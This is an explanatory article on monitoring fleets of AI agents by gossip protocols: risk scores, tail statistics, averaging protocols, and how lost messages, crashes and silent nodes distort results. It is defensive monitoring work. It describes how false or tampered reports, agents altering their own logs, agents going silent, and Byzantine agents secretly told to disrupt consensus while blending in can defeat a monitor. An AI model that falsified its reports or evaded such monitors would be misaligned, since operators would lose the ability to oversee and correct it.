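# Monitoring a fleet of AI agents by gossip when some reports are false

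## The problem: measuring the worst behaviour in a fleet without a central collector

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and reading the result. Organisations that find an agent useful tend to run many copies at once, all on the same model but each with its own task and permissions. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call a population of agents a fleet and give examples from coding, patient triage and finance. Each running copy is an instance, and n is the number of instances in the fleet.

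A fleet's operator wants to know how the fleet behaves as a whole, and especially how badly its worst agents behave. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) treats such questions as epidemiology. A cohort study tracks the actual behaviour of many agents, much as regulators monitor a drug after approving it, whereas most evaluations measure what an agent can do.

The obvious way to compute a fleet-wide statistic, such as an average or a percentile, is to send every instance's record to one machine. In a gossip protocol, the instances instead exchange small messages with randomly chosen peers, and after some number of rounds each holds an estimate of the statistic. Computer scientists worked out the mathematics for networks of ordinary computers, so applying it to AI agents needs separate justification. The hard part is that some reports may be false, and a measure of the worst behaviour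 depends on reports from the instances that behave worst.

### A score for each instance

Comparing instances requires a number for each one. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. As they acknowledge, nobody can observe that quantity directly in a running system, so a monitor has to use a proxy.

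A simple proxy is the share of an instance's actions that a local check flags. If instance i took a(i) actions in the last hour and the check flagged f(i) of them, its risk score is

x(i) = f(i) / a(i).

If a check flags 8 of an instance's 400 actions, the instance scores 0.02. The check might be a list of forbidden commands, a second model that reads the transcript, or a statistical test. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a statistical test that measures how far each agent's behaviour over 100 invocations has moved from a validated baseline, then divides the result by a threshold. In its simulation, the seven agents with injected drift had ratios from 3.3 to 8.3, and the other ten had ratios between roughly 0.6 and 0.9. Real drift may be harder to distinguish from normal behaviour.

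Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, explain why permissions alone cannot replace such a score. An agent can stay within its permissions and still become unsafe because the pattern of its actions shifts. One transfer of $4,800 is unremarkable, but five in a row to the same destination look like an attempt to stay under a reporting limit. Their software compares recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with those from a reference period, but they leave a quantitative test of it to later work.

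Scores of this kind have weaknesses that no method of combining them will fix. A check on single actions will miss the five transfers. Logs also have gaps, and *agent-risk* (2026) lists partial records among the features that make an agent's risk hard to establish, even for the organisation that runs the agent and holds its logs. The share of flagged actions is also noisy when an instance has taken few actions. If the check wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, a harmless instance that took only four actions has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, and so of a score of 0.25 or more. An instance with 400 harmless actions will practically never score that high. A sensible operator reduces this noise by setting a minimum number of actions or a longer time window.

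The example used throughout is a fleet of 10,000 instances, each with a score from 0 to 1. The operator has set an alarm threshold of 0.2, and 100 instances score above it.

### Measures of the tail

The average is a poor guide to those hundred. Suppose they each score 0.5 and the other 9,900 each score 0.01. The fleet average is then 0.0149. A fleet in which every instance scored 0.0149 would have the same average but no instances to worry about.

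Three other statistics describe the upper end of the scores. Their definitions use s(r), the score at rank r when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, so s(1) is the lowest score and s(n) is the highest.

The tail quantile at level φ is the score that a share φ of the fleet does not exceed:

Q(φ) = s(⌈φn⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The 99th percentile is Q(0.99), which in a fleet of 10,000 is the score at rank 9,900.

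The exceedance fraction fixes the score and asks for the share:

E(T) = (number of instances with x(i) > T) / n.

In the example, E(0.2) is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Data centre operators already use this measure. *Approximate Quantiles for Datacenter Telemetry Monitoring* (Lim, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) describes how operators declare a performance crisis once a certain fraction of machines breaks a limit on, say, response time.

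Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average score among the instances above the tail quantile. When k = φn is a whole number,

ES(φ) = (s(k+1) + s(k+2) + … + s(n)) / (n − k).

The measure comes from finance. Nagaraj and Lee use it to average over the worst states that a fleet's environment might be in, whereas a fleet monitor averages over the worst instances in one time window.

| Fleet of 10,000 | Average | 99.5th percentile | Exceedance fraction above 0.2 | Expected shortfall at 0.99 |
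|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.0149 | 0.0149 | 0.0149 | 0 | 0.0149 |
| 9,900 at 0.01 and 100 at 0.5 | 0.0149 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 9,900 at 0.01 and 100 at 0.9 | 0.0189 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The exceedance fraction is the same for the second and third fleets because it only counts the scores past the threshold. A quantile depends on the score at one rank and doesn't depend on how bad the scores beyond it are. Expected shortfall depends on every score in the tail, which makes it appealing but also means that a few invented scores can change it.

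The quantile and the exceedance fraction carry the same information, so a monitor may estimate whichever is easier. The 99th percentile is above 0.2 exactly when more than 1% of instances score above 0.2. For example, if exactly 100 of 10,000 instances score above 0.2, the 99th percentile is the score at rank 9,900, which is the highest score that does not exceed 0.2. One more instance above 0.2 would lift the 99th percentile over the threshold.

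### Counting instances or counting actions

All these formulas weight every instance equally. An operator might prefer to weight each instance by the number of actions it took, because harm comes from actions. The weighted quantile is then the lowest score t such that instances scoring t or less took at least a share φ of all actions.

The choice of weighting can reverse the result. Suppose each of the 9,900 ordinary instances takes 100 actions in the window. If the hundred bad ones take 10 actions each, they account for about 0.1% of the fleet's actions, so the action-weighted 99th percentile falls among the ordinary instances. If they take 10,000 actions each, they account for just over half of all actions, so even the action-weighted median is above 0.2.

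Engineers who measure delays on websites face the same choice. *SQUAD* (2022) points out that shoppers give up because of the slow pages they meet themselves, whatever the slowest 1% looks like across the site, so the tail of the pooled data can hide long delays that matter to individual users. It still concentrates on the busiest items, partly because a long delay there points to a recurring problem that is easier to find and more important to fix. For a fleet, this suggests weighting by instance to find copies that have gone wrong, and by action to judge how much harm the fleet may be doing. In a decentralised system, weighting by action requires each instance to report its number of actions as well as its score, and that number can also be false.

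### How small the rank error has to be

Approximate methods, including gossip, seldom return the score at exactly the right rank, but they usually guarantee a limit on the rank error. *Theory meets Practice at the Median* (2021) states the uniform version of this guarantee, in which the rank error is at most εn everywhere in the distribution. A query for the 99th percentile may then return any score whose rank is between (0.99 − ε)n and (0.99 + ε)n.

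In the example, even an ε of 0.01 permits any rank from 9,800 to 10,000, which is anything from the 98th percentile to the maximum. If the hundred bad instances score 0.5 and the rest score 0.01, a method can return either 0.01 or 0.5 and still meet its guarantee.

A little arithmetic shows what the operator can rely on. Suppose the alarm goes off when the returned value exceeds 0.2. The alarm is certain only if the lowest permitted rank already lies in the bad group, which requires

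E(0.2) > 1 − φ + ε,

and silence is certain only if even the highest permitted rank lies outside it:

E(0.2) ≤ 1 − φ − ε.

With φ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the alarm is certain to sound only when more than 200 instances are above the threshold, and certain to stay silent only when none are. For any number from 1 to 200, it may or may not sound. With ε = 0.001, this uncertain range shrinks to between 91 and 110 instances. The estimate is not much use unless the error is a small fraction of the tail, such as the tenth in this second case.

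Lim and colleagues measured the effect on real data, using a window of 100,000 network delays inside Microsoft data centres and a rank error of 0.02. The error hardly mattered around the median, where the exact value was 798 microseconds and the permitted answers ran from 781 to 814. At the 99th percentile, the exact value was 1,874 microseconds, but the permitted answers ran from 1,516 to 74,265, the largest delay in the window. They conclude that operators who compare a quantile with a threshold should care about the error in its value, which a rank guarantee does not bound. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (2020) cites a similar jump in web response times, from 2 seconds at the 98.5th percentile to 20 seconds at the 99.5th.

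One remedy is to permit less error towards the top. A relative guarantee for the upper tail bounds the rank error by ε(n − r) at rank r of n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the error at rank 9,900 is at most ten ranks, the same as with a uniform ε of 0.001, and the bound is tighter at higher ranks.

### Drift that individual checks miss

An operator might ask why a fleet statistic is necessary if every instance has its own check and threshold. Nagaraj (2026) gives one answer in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, using a mathematical model of ten agents that adapt while they run. Each agent's state consists of four numbers that represent how far adaptation has moved it from a reference point. Random noise disturbs the state, and a restoring force pulls it back. The risk measure is half the squared distance from the reference point, and with no other influences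 it settles at a mean of about 0.025 per agent.

Nagaraj then added the same small constant push to all ten agents. The individual rule flagged an agent if its long-run mean rose above a threshold of about 0.0498, twice the normal level. With the push, the agents' means lay between 0.036 and 0.044, so the rule flagged none of them. The joint rule added up the ten values and raised an alarm if the total exceeded about 0.373, one and a half times the normal sum. The total was 0.414, so the joint rule raised an alarm.

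This result comes partly from the thresholds. Each agent's mean rose by about two thirds, and so did the sum, but the joint rule fired because it had a stricter threshold of one and a half times the normal level. At that threshold, the individual rule would have fired for nine of the ten agents. The joint rule can be stricter without causing more false alarms because independent noise in a sum of K agents grows only with the square root of K, while a shared push grows with K. In a fleet of 10,000 agents with independent noise, the fleet average fluctuates a hundred times less than a single score, so a shift too small to see in one agent is clear in the average.

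The joint statistic in this model is a sum, so it measures the whole fleet rather than its tail. The fraction of agents above the individual threshold would have been zero both before and after the push. A fleet monitor therefore needs an average or a median to detect a slight shift in all agents, as well as a tail measure to detect a large deviation in a few.

Nagaraj's study is theoretical and numerical, and models agents as linear equations with random noise. He writes that the simulations check his analysis of that model and are not evidence of how production systems behave. The theorem shows that a shared drift can go undetected by individual thresholds, but not how often this happens with real agents.

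### For and against a central collector

A central collector is the simplest way to compute a statistic for a fleet. The amount of data is not an obstacle, since 10,000 scores of eight bytes each come to 80 kilobytes. Lim and colleagues describe monitoring systems for hundreds of thousands of servers that take in millions of events a second, and they deployed their own method in production data centres. A collector that holds all the scores can compute any quantile exactly, then recompute it with a different threshold or weighting.

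A central collector can also name the hundred instances. A percentile computed by gossip shows only that about 1% of the fleet is above the threshold, which is of limited help to an operator who wants to shut those instances down. Full records also matter when the harm comes from a combination of steps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a constructed case in which one agent's approval screen lists three tools and another's lists four, but no screen shows the eleven-tool sequence that the joined workflows trigger. The case comes from a catalogue of threats compiled with the help of generative AI, but the difficulty is easy to recognise. Scores that each instance computes from its own log will not reveal such a sequence, however well the fleet combines them.

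The reasons for doing without a central collector concern trust and control more than cost. A collector is a single point of failure, and it may go down during the same incident the operator needs to measure. An attacker who takes control of it can report that the fleet is behaving well, and nobody else has the data to show otherwise. Some existing proposals depend on this kind of trust. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) scores changes in an agent's configuration files for a tendency to seek out data. It treats its embedding model and runtime server as trusted intermediaries and lists stronger integrity checks as future work.

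Whether a central collector is practical also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, but none has authority over the others' agents. Open environments have no governing body. A single owner can order all instances to report to one place. Members of a federation have to agree on who runs the collector, and each must hand over records that may reveal its customers, workload or failures. Writing about banks and their models, Nagaraj argues that gathering sensitive material in one place creates a new exposure, and that confidentiality agreements do not stop leaks.

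In the simplest form of gossip, each instance sends its raw score to unknown peers, so keeping scores private takes further measures. For a single owner with sound infrastructure, the collector is therefore the natural default, and gossip is at most a second measurement that does not depend on it. The case for gossip is stronger when several owners will accept a shared figure but not a shared database.

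### Gossip and its faults

*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) proposes coordinating AI agents by gossip, in which each node periodically exchanges information with a random neighbour, so that knowledge spreads like a rumour or an infection. A node is either an AI instance or a small monitoring program that runs beside it and sends messages on its behalf.

The theory usually divides time into rounds. In each round, every node picks one peer at random and either sends it a value (a push) or requests one from it (a pull). If all 10,000 nodes pull, each receives exactly one answer, although some peers have to answer several requests. If they all push, the messages are spread unevenly, and about 37% of the nodes receive nothing in that round. News spreads quickly either way. With pushes alone, the number of nodes that have the news can at most double in each round, so news from one node needs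 at least 14 rounds to reach all 10,000, and good protocols need only a modest multiple of that.

A guarantee against one kind of fault may give no protection against another. When a node crashes, it stops and sends nothing more. The fleet loses that node's score and possibly the partial results it was holding for others.

A false input is a wrong score from a node that otherwise follows the protocol. The monitoring program may have a bug, or the instance may have tampered with its own log. The computation then runs exactly as it would if the instance really had that score, so no protocol that works from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. In the example, if the hundred bad instances all report 0, a correct computation finds no instance above the threshold.

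In a protocol deviation, a node alters, invents or withholds messages while the computation is running. It may send different values to different peers, or change the values it passes on, and so damage the contributions of nodes that reported honestly. A Byzantine node is one that may behave in any way, including in concert with others. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) used language models as such nodes. Several agents had to agree on one whole number, and the experimenters secretly instructed some of them to disrupt the game while blending in, and to vote to end it only if the honest agents had agreed despite the disruption.

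Theorists measure the strength of such an attack by the adversarial fraction β, the share of nodes whose messages an adversary can change in a round. In a fleet of 10,000, a β of 0.01 lets an adversary change the messages of 100 nodes in each round, as many nodes as there are in the tail the operator is trying to measure.

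## Gossip averaging and its tolerance of crashes, from 1987

Gossip protocols began as a way to keep copies of a database in agreement. In the mid-1980s, Xerox ran a worldwide network on which several hundred servers held a directory of names and machine addresses. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989), on work first presented in 1987, describes how updates to this directory were overloading the network. A server that received an update mailed it to all the others. At night, pairs of servers also compared their copies, and if they disagreed, they mailed the correct entry to every site. For a part of the directory held at 300 sites, this could produce 90,000 messages in one night, far more than the network could carry.

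The remedy was to keep the comparisons but drop the mailing that followed them. Each server periodically picks another, and the two compare their data and resolve any differences, so updates spread from server to server.

### How fast news spreads

Suppose one node has the news and every node that has it pushes it to one random peer per round. According to Demers and colleagues, the expected number of rounds until everyone has it is

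log₂(n) + ln(n) + a constant,

which for 10,000 nodes is 13.3 + 9.2, or about 23 rounds plus the constant.

Each term corresponds to one phase of the spread. The first, log₂(n), covers the early rounds, when the number of informed nodes roughly doubles each round because almost every push reaches a node without the news. Towards the end, nearly every node is pushing, but each round of pushes still misses about 1/e of the nodes, or 37%. The uninformed group therefore shrinks to about 37% of its size each round, and informing all of it takes about ln(n) rounds.

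Pulling is much faster in this last phase. A node without the news stays uninformed only if the peer it asks is also uninformed, so a share p of uninformed nodes becomes p² after one round. If 100 of 10,000 nodes still lack the news, one round of pulls leaves about one. Pushing leaves about 37 after one round, 14 after two and 5 after three.

### Push-sum

Nodes can copy news freely because receiving it twice has no effect. A duplicated score, however, would count twice in a sum, so an averaging protocol has to move numbers between nodes without duplicating or losing any.

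Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, solved this with a protocol called push-sum. Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2010), in *Dependability in Aggregation by Averaging*, set out its steps:

1. Node i starts with a sum S(i), equal to its score x(i), and a weight W(i), equal to 1.
2. In each round it splits both numbers in half, keeps one half of each and sends the other halves to a random peer.
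3. It adds whatever arrives to the halves it kept. The totals are its new sum and weight.
4. Its estimate of the fleet average is S(i)/W(i).

The weight is necessary because random pushes arrive unevenly. A node that receives three messages in a round has a large sum, but its weight grows too, so the ratio of sum to weight stays on the right scale.

Four nodes have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, which average 0.3. Each cell shows the sum, the weight and their ratio.

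| Round | Messages | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.8/1 = 0.8 | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 |
| 1 | A→B, B→C, C→B, D→A | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 | 0.2/1 = 0.2 | 0/0.5 = 0 |
| 2 | A→D, B→C, C→A, D→B | 0.3/1 = 0.3 | 0.3/1 = 0.3 | 0.4/1.25 = 0.32 | 0.2/0.75 = 0.267 |
| 3 | A→C, B→D, C→D, D→B | 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 | 0.25/0.875 = 0.286 | 0.35/1.125 = 0.311 | 0.45/1.5 = 0.3 |

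In the first round, for example, B keeps 0.2 of its sum and receives 0.4 from A and 0 from C, so its new sum is 0.6. Its new weight is 1.5.

In every row the four sums add up to 1.2 and the four weights to 4. This property is called mass conservation, and it's the reason the protocol gives the right answer. If all the ratios settle on one value, that value has to be 1.2/4. (Jesus and colleagues print the conserved quantity as the sum of the ratios, but that sum does change: it is 1.2 at the start and 1.0 after the first round.)

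A short calculation shows how fast the ratios settle. Write μ for the true average and let

d(i) = S(i) − μW(i),

which is zero when node i's estimate is exact. Conservation makes the d(i) add up to zero. Splitting d(i) into two halves gives two pieces whose squares add up to half of d(i)². When pieces from different nodes meet, the extra terms cancel on average because the deviations add up to zero. The total of the squared deviations therefore falls by about half in each round. With scores between 0 and 1 it starts at no more than n, and once it is below ε² no single deviation can exceed ε. That takes about log₂(n) + 2 log₂(1/ε) rounds.

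A full proof must also deal with unlucky rounds and with nodes whose weight happens to be small. Haeupler, Mohapatra and Su (2017) report in *Optimal Gossip Algorithms for Exact and Approximate Quantile Computations* that Kempe and colleagues proved a bound of O(log n + log 1/ε) rounds, meaning at most a constant multiple of that expression. Here ε is the relative error in the sum, not a rank error.

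### Counting the instances above the threshold

Push-sum can compute the exceedance fraction by averaging one starting value from each instance, 1 if its score is above the alarm threshold and 0 otherwise. In the fleet of 10,000 with 100 instances above 0.2, the average is 0.01, which is E(0.2).

The squared deviations start at a total of 99. Every deviation is below 0.001 once the total falls below one millionth, which takes about 27 rounds, plus a few more for nodes with small weights. An error of 0.001 in the exceedance fraction corresponds to ten instances, the same as the rank error that made the alarm usable in the earlier example. Repeating the count with other thresholds would locate a quantile.

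These 27 rounds take 270,000 messages of two numbers each, whereas a central collector would need only 10,000. Gossip spreads the load evenly and gives every node the answer, but it does not save traffic in a fleet where every instance can reach a collector directly.

Other starting values give other statistics, because the ratios tend to the total of the sums divided by the total of the weights. If each instance starts with its number of flagged actions f(i) as the sum and its total number of actions a(i) as the weight, the result is the share of the fleet's actions that the checks flagged. If every node starts with a sum of 1, and one node has a weight of 1 while the rest have 0, the ratios tend to n, the size of the fleet.

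### Pairwise averaging

*Gossip-based Aggregation in Large Dynamic Networks* (Jelasity, Montresor and Babaoglu, 2005) uses a simpler exchange that needs no weights. A node sends its current value to a random peer, the peer replies with its own, and both adopt the average of the two values, which leaves the total unchanged.

The measure of progress is the variance of the values across the network. An exchange between two random nodes removes, on average, a share 1/(n − 1) of the variance, so n exchanges leave about 37%. If every node starts one exchange per cycle, which ensures that every node takes part, about 30% remains after one cycle. The best possible pairing with the same number of exchanges would leave 25%, but someone would have to plan the pairs for the whole network. Simulations with between 100 and a million nodes closely matched the predicted figures.

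These percentages do not depend on the size of the network because the variance describes a typical node. The push-sum bound does depend on it, through log n, because the bound requires every node to be accurate.

### Why poor connectivity slows averaging

So far any node could contact any other. Agents in separate customer environments may be able to reach only a few peers, and then the speed of averaging depends heavily on the shape of the network. Boyd and colleagues analysed pairwise averaging on arbitrary graphs in 2006. They describe the exchanges by a matrix whose eigenvalues determine how quickly the nodes' values converge.

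Almeida, Baquero and colleagues (2011), in *Fault-Tolerant Aggregation*, prove a related bound for a protocol in which every node exchanges values with all its neighbours in each round. It depends on the conductance Φ of the network, which measures its worst bottleneck. Take any group of at most half the nodes and work out what share of the group's mass leaves it in one round. The conductance is the smallest such share over all possible groups. The relative error at every node is then at most ξ after

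2 ln(n/ξ) / Φ²

rounds.

In a ring of 10,000 nodes, this protocol has each node pass a quarter of its value to each of its two neighbours. Half of the ring, 5,000 nodes, loses value only at its two ends, a quarter of a node's value at each, so Φ is 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001. If all 10,000 nodes are neighbours of one another, Φ is about 0.25. For a relative error of 10%, the bound is about 370 rounds on the fully connected network and 2.3 billion on the ring.

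The bound is loose, but averaging on the ring is still slow. Mass moves along the ring like a random walker, whose distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so evening out the two sides takes tens of millions of rounds. Two large groups of agents joined by a single gateway would have a similar bottleneck.

A few random links are enough to avoid this. Jelasity and colleagues had each node keep a list of 30 peers and refresh it by gossip, and averaging was then almost as fast as on a random network. The network also doesn't have to be connected at every moment. *Convergence Rate Analysis of Distributed Gossip (Linear Parameter) Estimation* (Kar and Moura, 2010) studies sensors that keep taking noisy measurements while their links fail at random. Every sensor's estimate still converges to the truth if the network is connected on average and the sensors together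 observe everything they need to estimate.

### A simulation with five predictors

Alzahrani (2026), in *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation*, tested the shape of the network and failed exchanges. The agents were five statistical models that estimated the probability that a bacterial infection had caused an adult's sore throat. All the patients were simulated, in 90 runs of 3,000 test cases each. For every case, the five estimates started at different nodes, and pairs of neighbouring nodes then averaged their values.

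The network was a complete graph, a ring, or a star in which four nodes could communicate only with a central one. Exchanges failed with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.5. The table shows, in millionths, the variance of the estimates around their mean after eight attempted exchanges. The variance started at 651 millionths.

| Network | No failures | 20% fail | 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65 | 109 | 223 |
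| Ring | 89 | 134 | 238 |
| Star | 125 | 175 | 281 |

The top row can be calculated without a simulation. With five nodes, a successful exchange between random partners removes a quarter of the variance on average, so eight exchanges leave 0.75⁸, or 10%. If a fifth of the exchanges fail, each attempt removes only 20% on average, and eight attempts leave 0.8⁸, or 17%. If half fail, 34% remains. The simulated values are within a fraction of a percentage point of these, so the experiment is a good check on the arithmetic. The ring and the star, which have fewer links, do worse even with only five nodes.

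The simulation is weaker evidence about faults in a fleet. A failed exchange left both nodes unchanged, so failures could slow the averaging but never shift the mean. Alzahrani notes that the simulation omits delays, correlated outages and malicious nodes, among other things. It also used no language models. He designed this part of the study after seeing how well the predictors performed, and calls it exploratory.

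One result that does apply to fleets is that the mean of the five estimates was slightly less accurate than the best single model. The mean's Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, was 0.06978, compared with 0.06937 for the model. Gossip brings nodes to the average of their inputs, so even perfect agreement would have been slightly less accurate than that model alone. If all the inputs share an error, the average has it too.

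### What a lost message does

Real networks lose single messages, which can change the answer. In the first round of the four-node example, A sends B half of its sum and half of its weight, 0.4 and 0.5. If that message disappears, the sums in the network add up to 0.8 and the weights to 3.5, so all four nodes will agree on 0.229 instead of the true average of 0.3. If C's message disappears instead, the network loses a weight of 0.5 but none of the sum, and the nodes will agree on 0.343.

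The damage depends on when the message is lost. After the third round, D sends 0.225 and 0.75, whose ratio is already 0.3, so losing that message doesn't change the final average.

In a large fleet, random losses also tend to cancel out. If 5% of messages are lost at random while the 10,000 instances count how many are above 0.2, the typical error is roughly one and a half instances in the hundred. Counting the whole fleet is more sensitive to lost messages, because all the weight starts at one node. If that node's first message is lost, half of the weight goes with it and the fleet appears twice its real size.

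Kempe and colleagues suggested that a sender whose message fails to arrive should add the lost halves back to its own. Jesus and colleagues object that the sender can't reliably know whether the message arrived. If it receives no acknowledgement, either the message or the acknowledgement may have been lost, and if the message did arrive, adding the halves back counts them twice. Delays slow push-sum down but don't change its result, as long as every message eventually arrives.

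Pairwise averaging has a different weakness, in that a lost reply can change the total because only one of the two nodes updates. Suppose A, with 0.8, contacts C, with 0. C changes its value to 0.4 and replies, but the reply never arrives and A stays at 0.8. The total has risen by 0.4. Losing the first message of an exchange only wastes a turn, since neither node updates.

Jesus and colleagues show that overlapping exchanges can do similar harm even when every message arrives. Suppose A holds 0.8, B holds 0.4 and C holds 0. A sends its value to C, but B contacts A before C's reply arrives, and A and B both move to 0.6. C averages its 0 with A's old value and moves to 0.4, while A averages C's reply of 0 with its new value and moves to 0.3. The three values now add up to 1.3 instead of 1.2. Nodes therefore have to finish one exchange before they take part in another.

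### Crashes, churn and restarts

When a node crashes, its current value is lost. Jelasity and colleagues simulated a network of 100,000 nodes that was estimating its own size when half the nodes crashed at once. If the crash came in the first few cycles, the estimate could be several times too high, or infinite if every node with a value above zero had crashed. By about the tenth cycle, the same crash had little effect on the estimate because the surviving nodes already held nearly the right value.

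They also derive a formula for the error when nodes crash at a steady rate. If 1% of the 10,000 instances crash before every cycle of pairwise averaging, a quarter of the fleet is gone after 30 cycles. The formula still gives a typical error of only about 0.00012 in an exceedance fraction of 0.01, or just over one instance in the hundred above the threshold. The formula assumes that crashes are random and don't depend on the value a node holds.

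Nodes that join during the computation cause another problem, because each brings a new value that changes the average. Jelasity and colleagues handle churn, the joining and leaving of nodes, by restarting the computation regularly. They divide time into epochs of, say, 30 cycles. At the end of an epoch, each node saves its estimate, takes a fresh reading and starts again. New nodes wait for the next epoch. Errors from crashes and lost messages therefore last for one epoch at most, but the published figure always describes the fleet as it was when the previous epoch began.

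Restarts also handle clocks that drift apart. Every message includes its epoch number. A node that receives a higher number than its own abandons its current computation and joins the newer epoch, so news of a new epoch spreads by gossip.

To reduce the chance of a poor estimate, nodes can run several computations in parallel, discard the lowest and highest thirds of the results, and average the rest. Jelasity and colleagues tested the whole design on 300 machines around the world that together ran up to 6,000 virtual nodes. They used 20 parallel computations and epochs of two and a half minutes. The network lost between 3% and 8% of messages, and its size varied between about 2,500 and 6,000 nodes. The estimates followed the true size closely.

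A fleet of AI agents could use the same scheme with little change, since an epoch of a few minutes is short compared with a scoring window of an hour. The instances would need to roughly align their windows, because if one reports on the last hour and another on the hour before, the result mixes two periods.

### Flow updating

Restarts limit how long an error lasts. Flow updating, which Jesus, Baquero and Almeida developed, repairs it while the computation is running. A node never gives away its original score. It keeps a record of the total it has passed to each neighbour since the start and the total that has come back, and works out its estimate afresh in every round:

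estimate = own score + all inflows − all outflows.

Each message contains the running total rather than the latest addition, so the next message makes up for a lost one, and duplicates do no harm.

In the version that Almeida and colleagues analyse, two nodes, A with a score of 0.8 and C with 0, both estimate 0.4 after the first round. In the second round A's message to C is lost, so C uses the older total and its estimate drops to 0.2 while A's remains at 0.4. In the third round the messages get through, and the estimates become 0.3 for A and 0.5 for C, which again add up to 0.8. One round later both are back at 0.4, whereas in push-sum the lost mass would never have returned.

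The method also handles crashes and changing scores. When a neighbour crashes, a node deletes the record of their exchanges and so gets back whatever it had sent. The remaining nodes then converge to the average of their own scores.

Almeida and colleagues give the first proof that a method of this kind converges. The proof holds when losses are random and below a limit, which is lower when nodes have more neighbours. Their version has a small bias. At a loss rate of f, the expected estimate can settle below the true average by up to a fraction f of that average, because some nodes are always using old totals. In their experiments, neither the original version nor a variant that predicts the missing totals had this bias, but they prove nothing about either. Flow updating also requires nodes to keep the same neighbours over time, because a node that picked a new peer from 10,000 in every round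 would soon have thousands of records to keep.

G-GAP, a network-monitoring protocol by Wuhib, Dam and colleagues (2008), extends push-sum so that neighbours can recover the mass of a crashed node. It works as long as neighbours do not fail within a short time of each other. That is reasonable to assume for independent hardware faults, but a bad model update could stop many AI instances at once, and an operator would most want the figure during such a common-cause failure.

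### When the riskiest instances are silent

All these repairs protect numbers that have entered the computation, but they can't restore a score that a node never sent. Suppose the hundred instances above 0.2 crash before the first round. The other 9,900 run the protocol without a fault and agree that the exceedance fraction is 0. Their 99th percentile and expected shortfall are both 0.01. These results are exact for the instances that took part, but they miss the whole tail.

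The estimate also depends heavily on when the instances crash. An instance that crashes after one push has already passed on half of its indicator. If all hundred do so, the estimate is 50/9,950, or about 0.005. If they crash after five rounds, other nodes hold about 97% of what the hundred contributed, and the estimate is nearly right.

Crashes may be related to risk. The same loop that raises an agent's score may also exhaust its memory. A safeguard can also remove risky instances. If a supervising program shuts down any instance that trips a serious check, the worst instances will be missing from the next epoch. Missing reports can also raise the estimate instead of lowering it. If half of the ordinary instances are idle and send nothing, the hundred bad ones make up 100 of 5,050 reports, and the estimate doubles to 0.02.

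Jesus and colleagues mention one partial remedy, keeping copies of each node's state with its neighbours. A neighbour could then submit the last known score of an instance that has stopped responding. This helps when an instance crashes after being scored, but not when it fails before its first score or when its behaviour has changed since the last one.

An operator who knows how many instances should be running can at least put limits on the error. If c reporting instances are above the threshold and m of the n instances are silent, the true exceedance fraction lies between

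c/n and (c + m)/n.

In the example, c is 0 and m is 100, so the fraction is between 0 and 0.01. The gossip count of participating nodes gives m if somebody keeps an independent list of the instances that should exist.

This range is m/n wide, so each silent instance adds as much uncertainty as one rank of error. If 300 of the 10,000 instances are offline for ordinary reasons and 20 of the rest are above 0.2, the exceedance fraction could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%, and more rounds of gossip will not narrow that range.

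## From averages to tail quantiles, 2003 to 2025

Nodes can compute an average by gossip because they can split numbers and add them in any order. A quantile depends on how the scores rank, and mixing scores destroys their ranking. Three established methods avoid this problem. Nodes can turn it into a series of counts, average a whole histogram at once, or repeatedly compare a few random scores and keep one of them. All three assume that every node follows the protocol and reports its true score.

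### Repeated counting

Push-sum can count the instances that score above any chosen value. To find the 99th percentile of 10,000 scores, the nodes pick a candidate value and count the scores above it. If there are more than 100, the 99th percentile is higher than the candidate. Otherwise, it is the candidate or lower. The nodes discard the part of the range that can't contain the answer and pick a new candidate from the rest.

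The simplest rule is to halve the range each time. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so ten counts narrow the answer to an interval of about 0.001. Each count takes up to about 31 rounds if its error must be below ten instances, or roughly 300 rounds in all. The nodes also have to agree on which half to keep. When the count is close to 100, their estimates may differ enough that they choose different halves, so one node has to announce the decision.

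Kempe and colleagues instead picked each candidate at random from the remaining scores. This finds the exact quantile in O(log² n) rounds, because it takes about log n candidates and the count for each takes about log n rounds. For rank 9,900 of 10,000, the expected number of candidates is 14. For an exact answer, each count must be right to within half an instance, which takes about 40 rounds of push-sum. Choosing each candidate and spreading it to every node takes about 23 more, so the total is close to 900 rounds.

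An operator with a fixed alarm threshold doesn't need this search, because the single count of about 27 rounds described earlier is enough. The search is worthwhile only when the operator wants the percentile itself, for example to track it from week to week or to choose a threshold.

The nodes can count at a hundred thresholds in a single run, instead of one after another, if each message contains a hundred numbers. The result is a histogram of the fleet's scores. The remaining problem is where to put the thresholds. Thresholds spaced 0.01 apart are fine for a score of 0.5 but can't distinguish 0.001 from 0.009.

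### Sketches and merging

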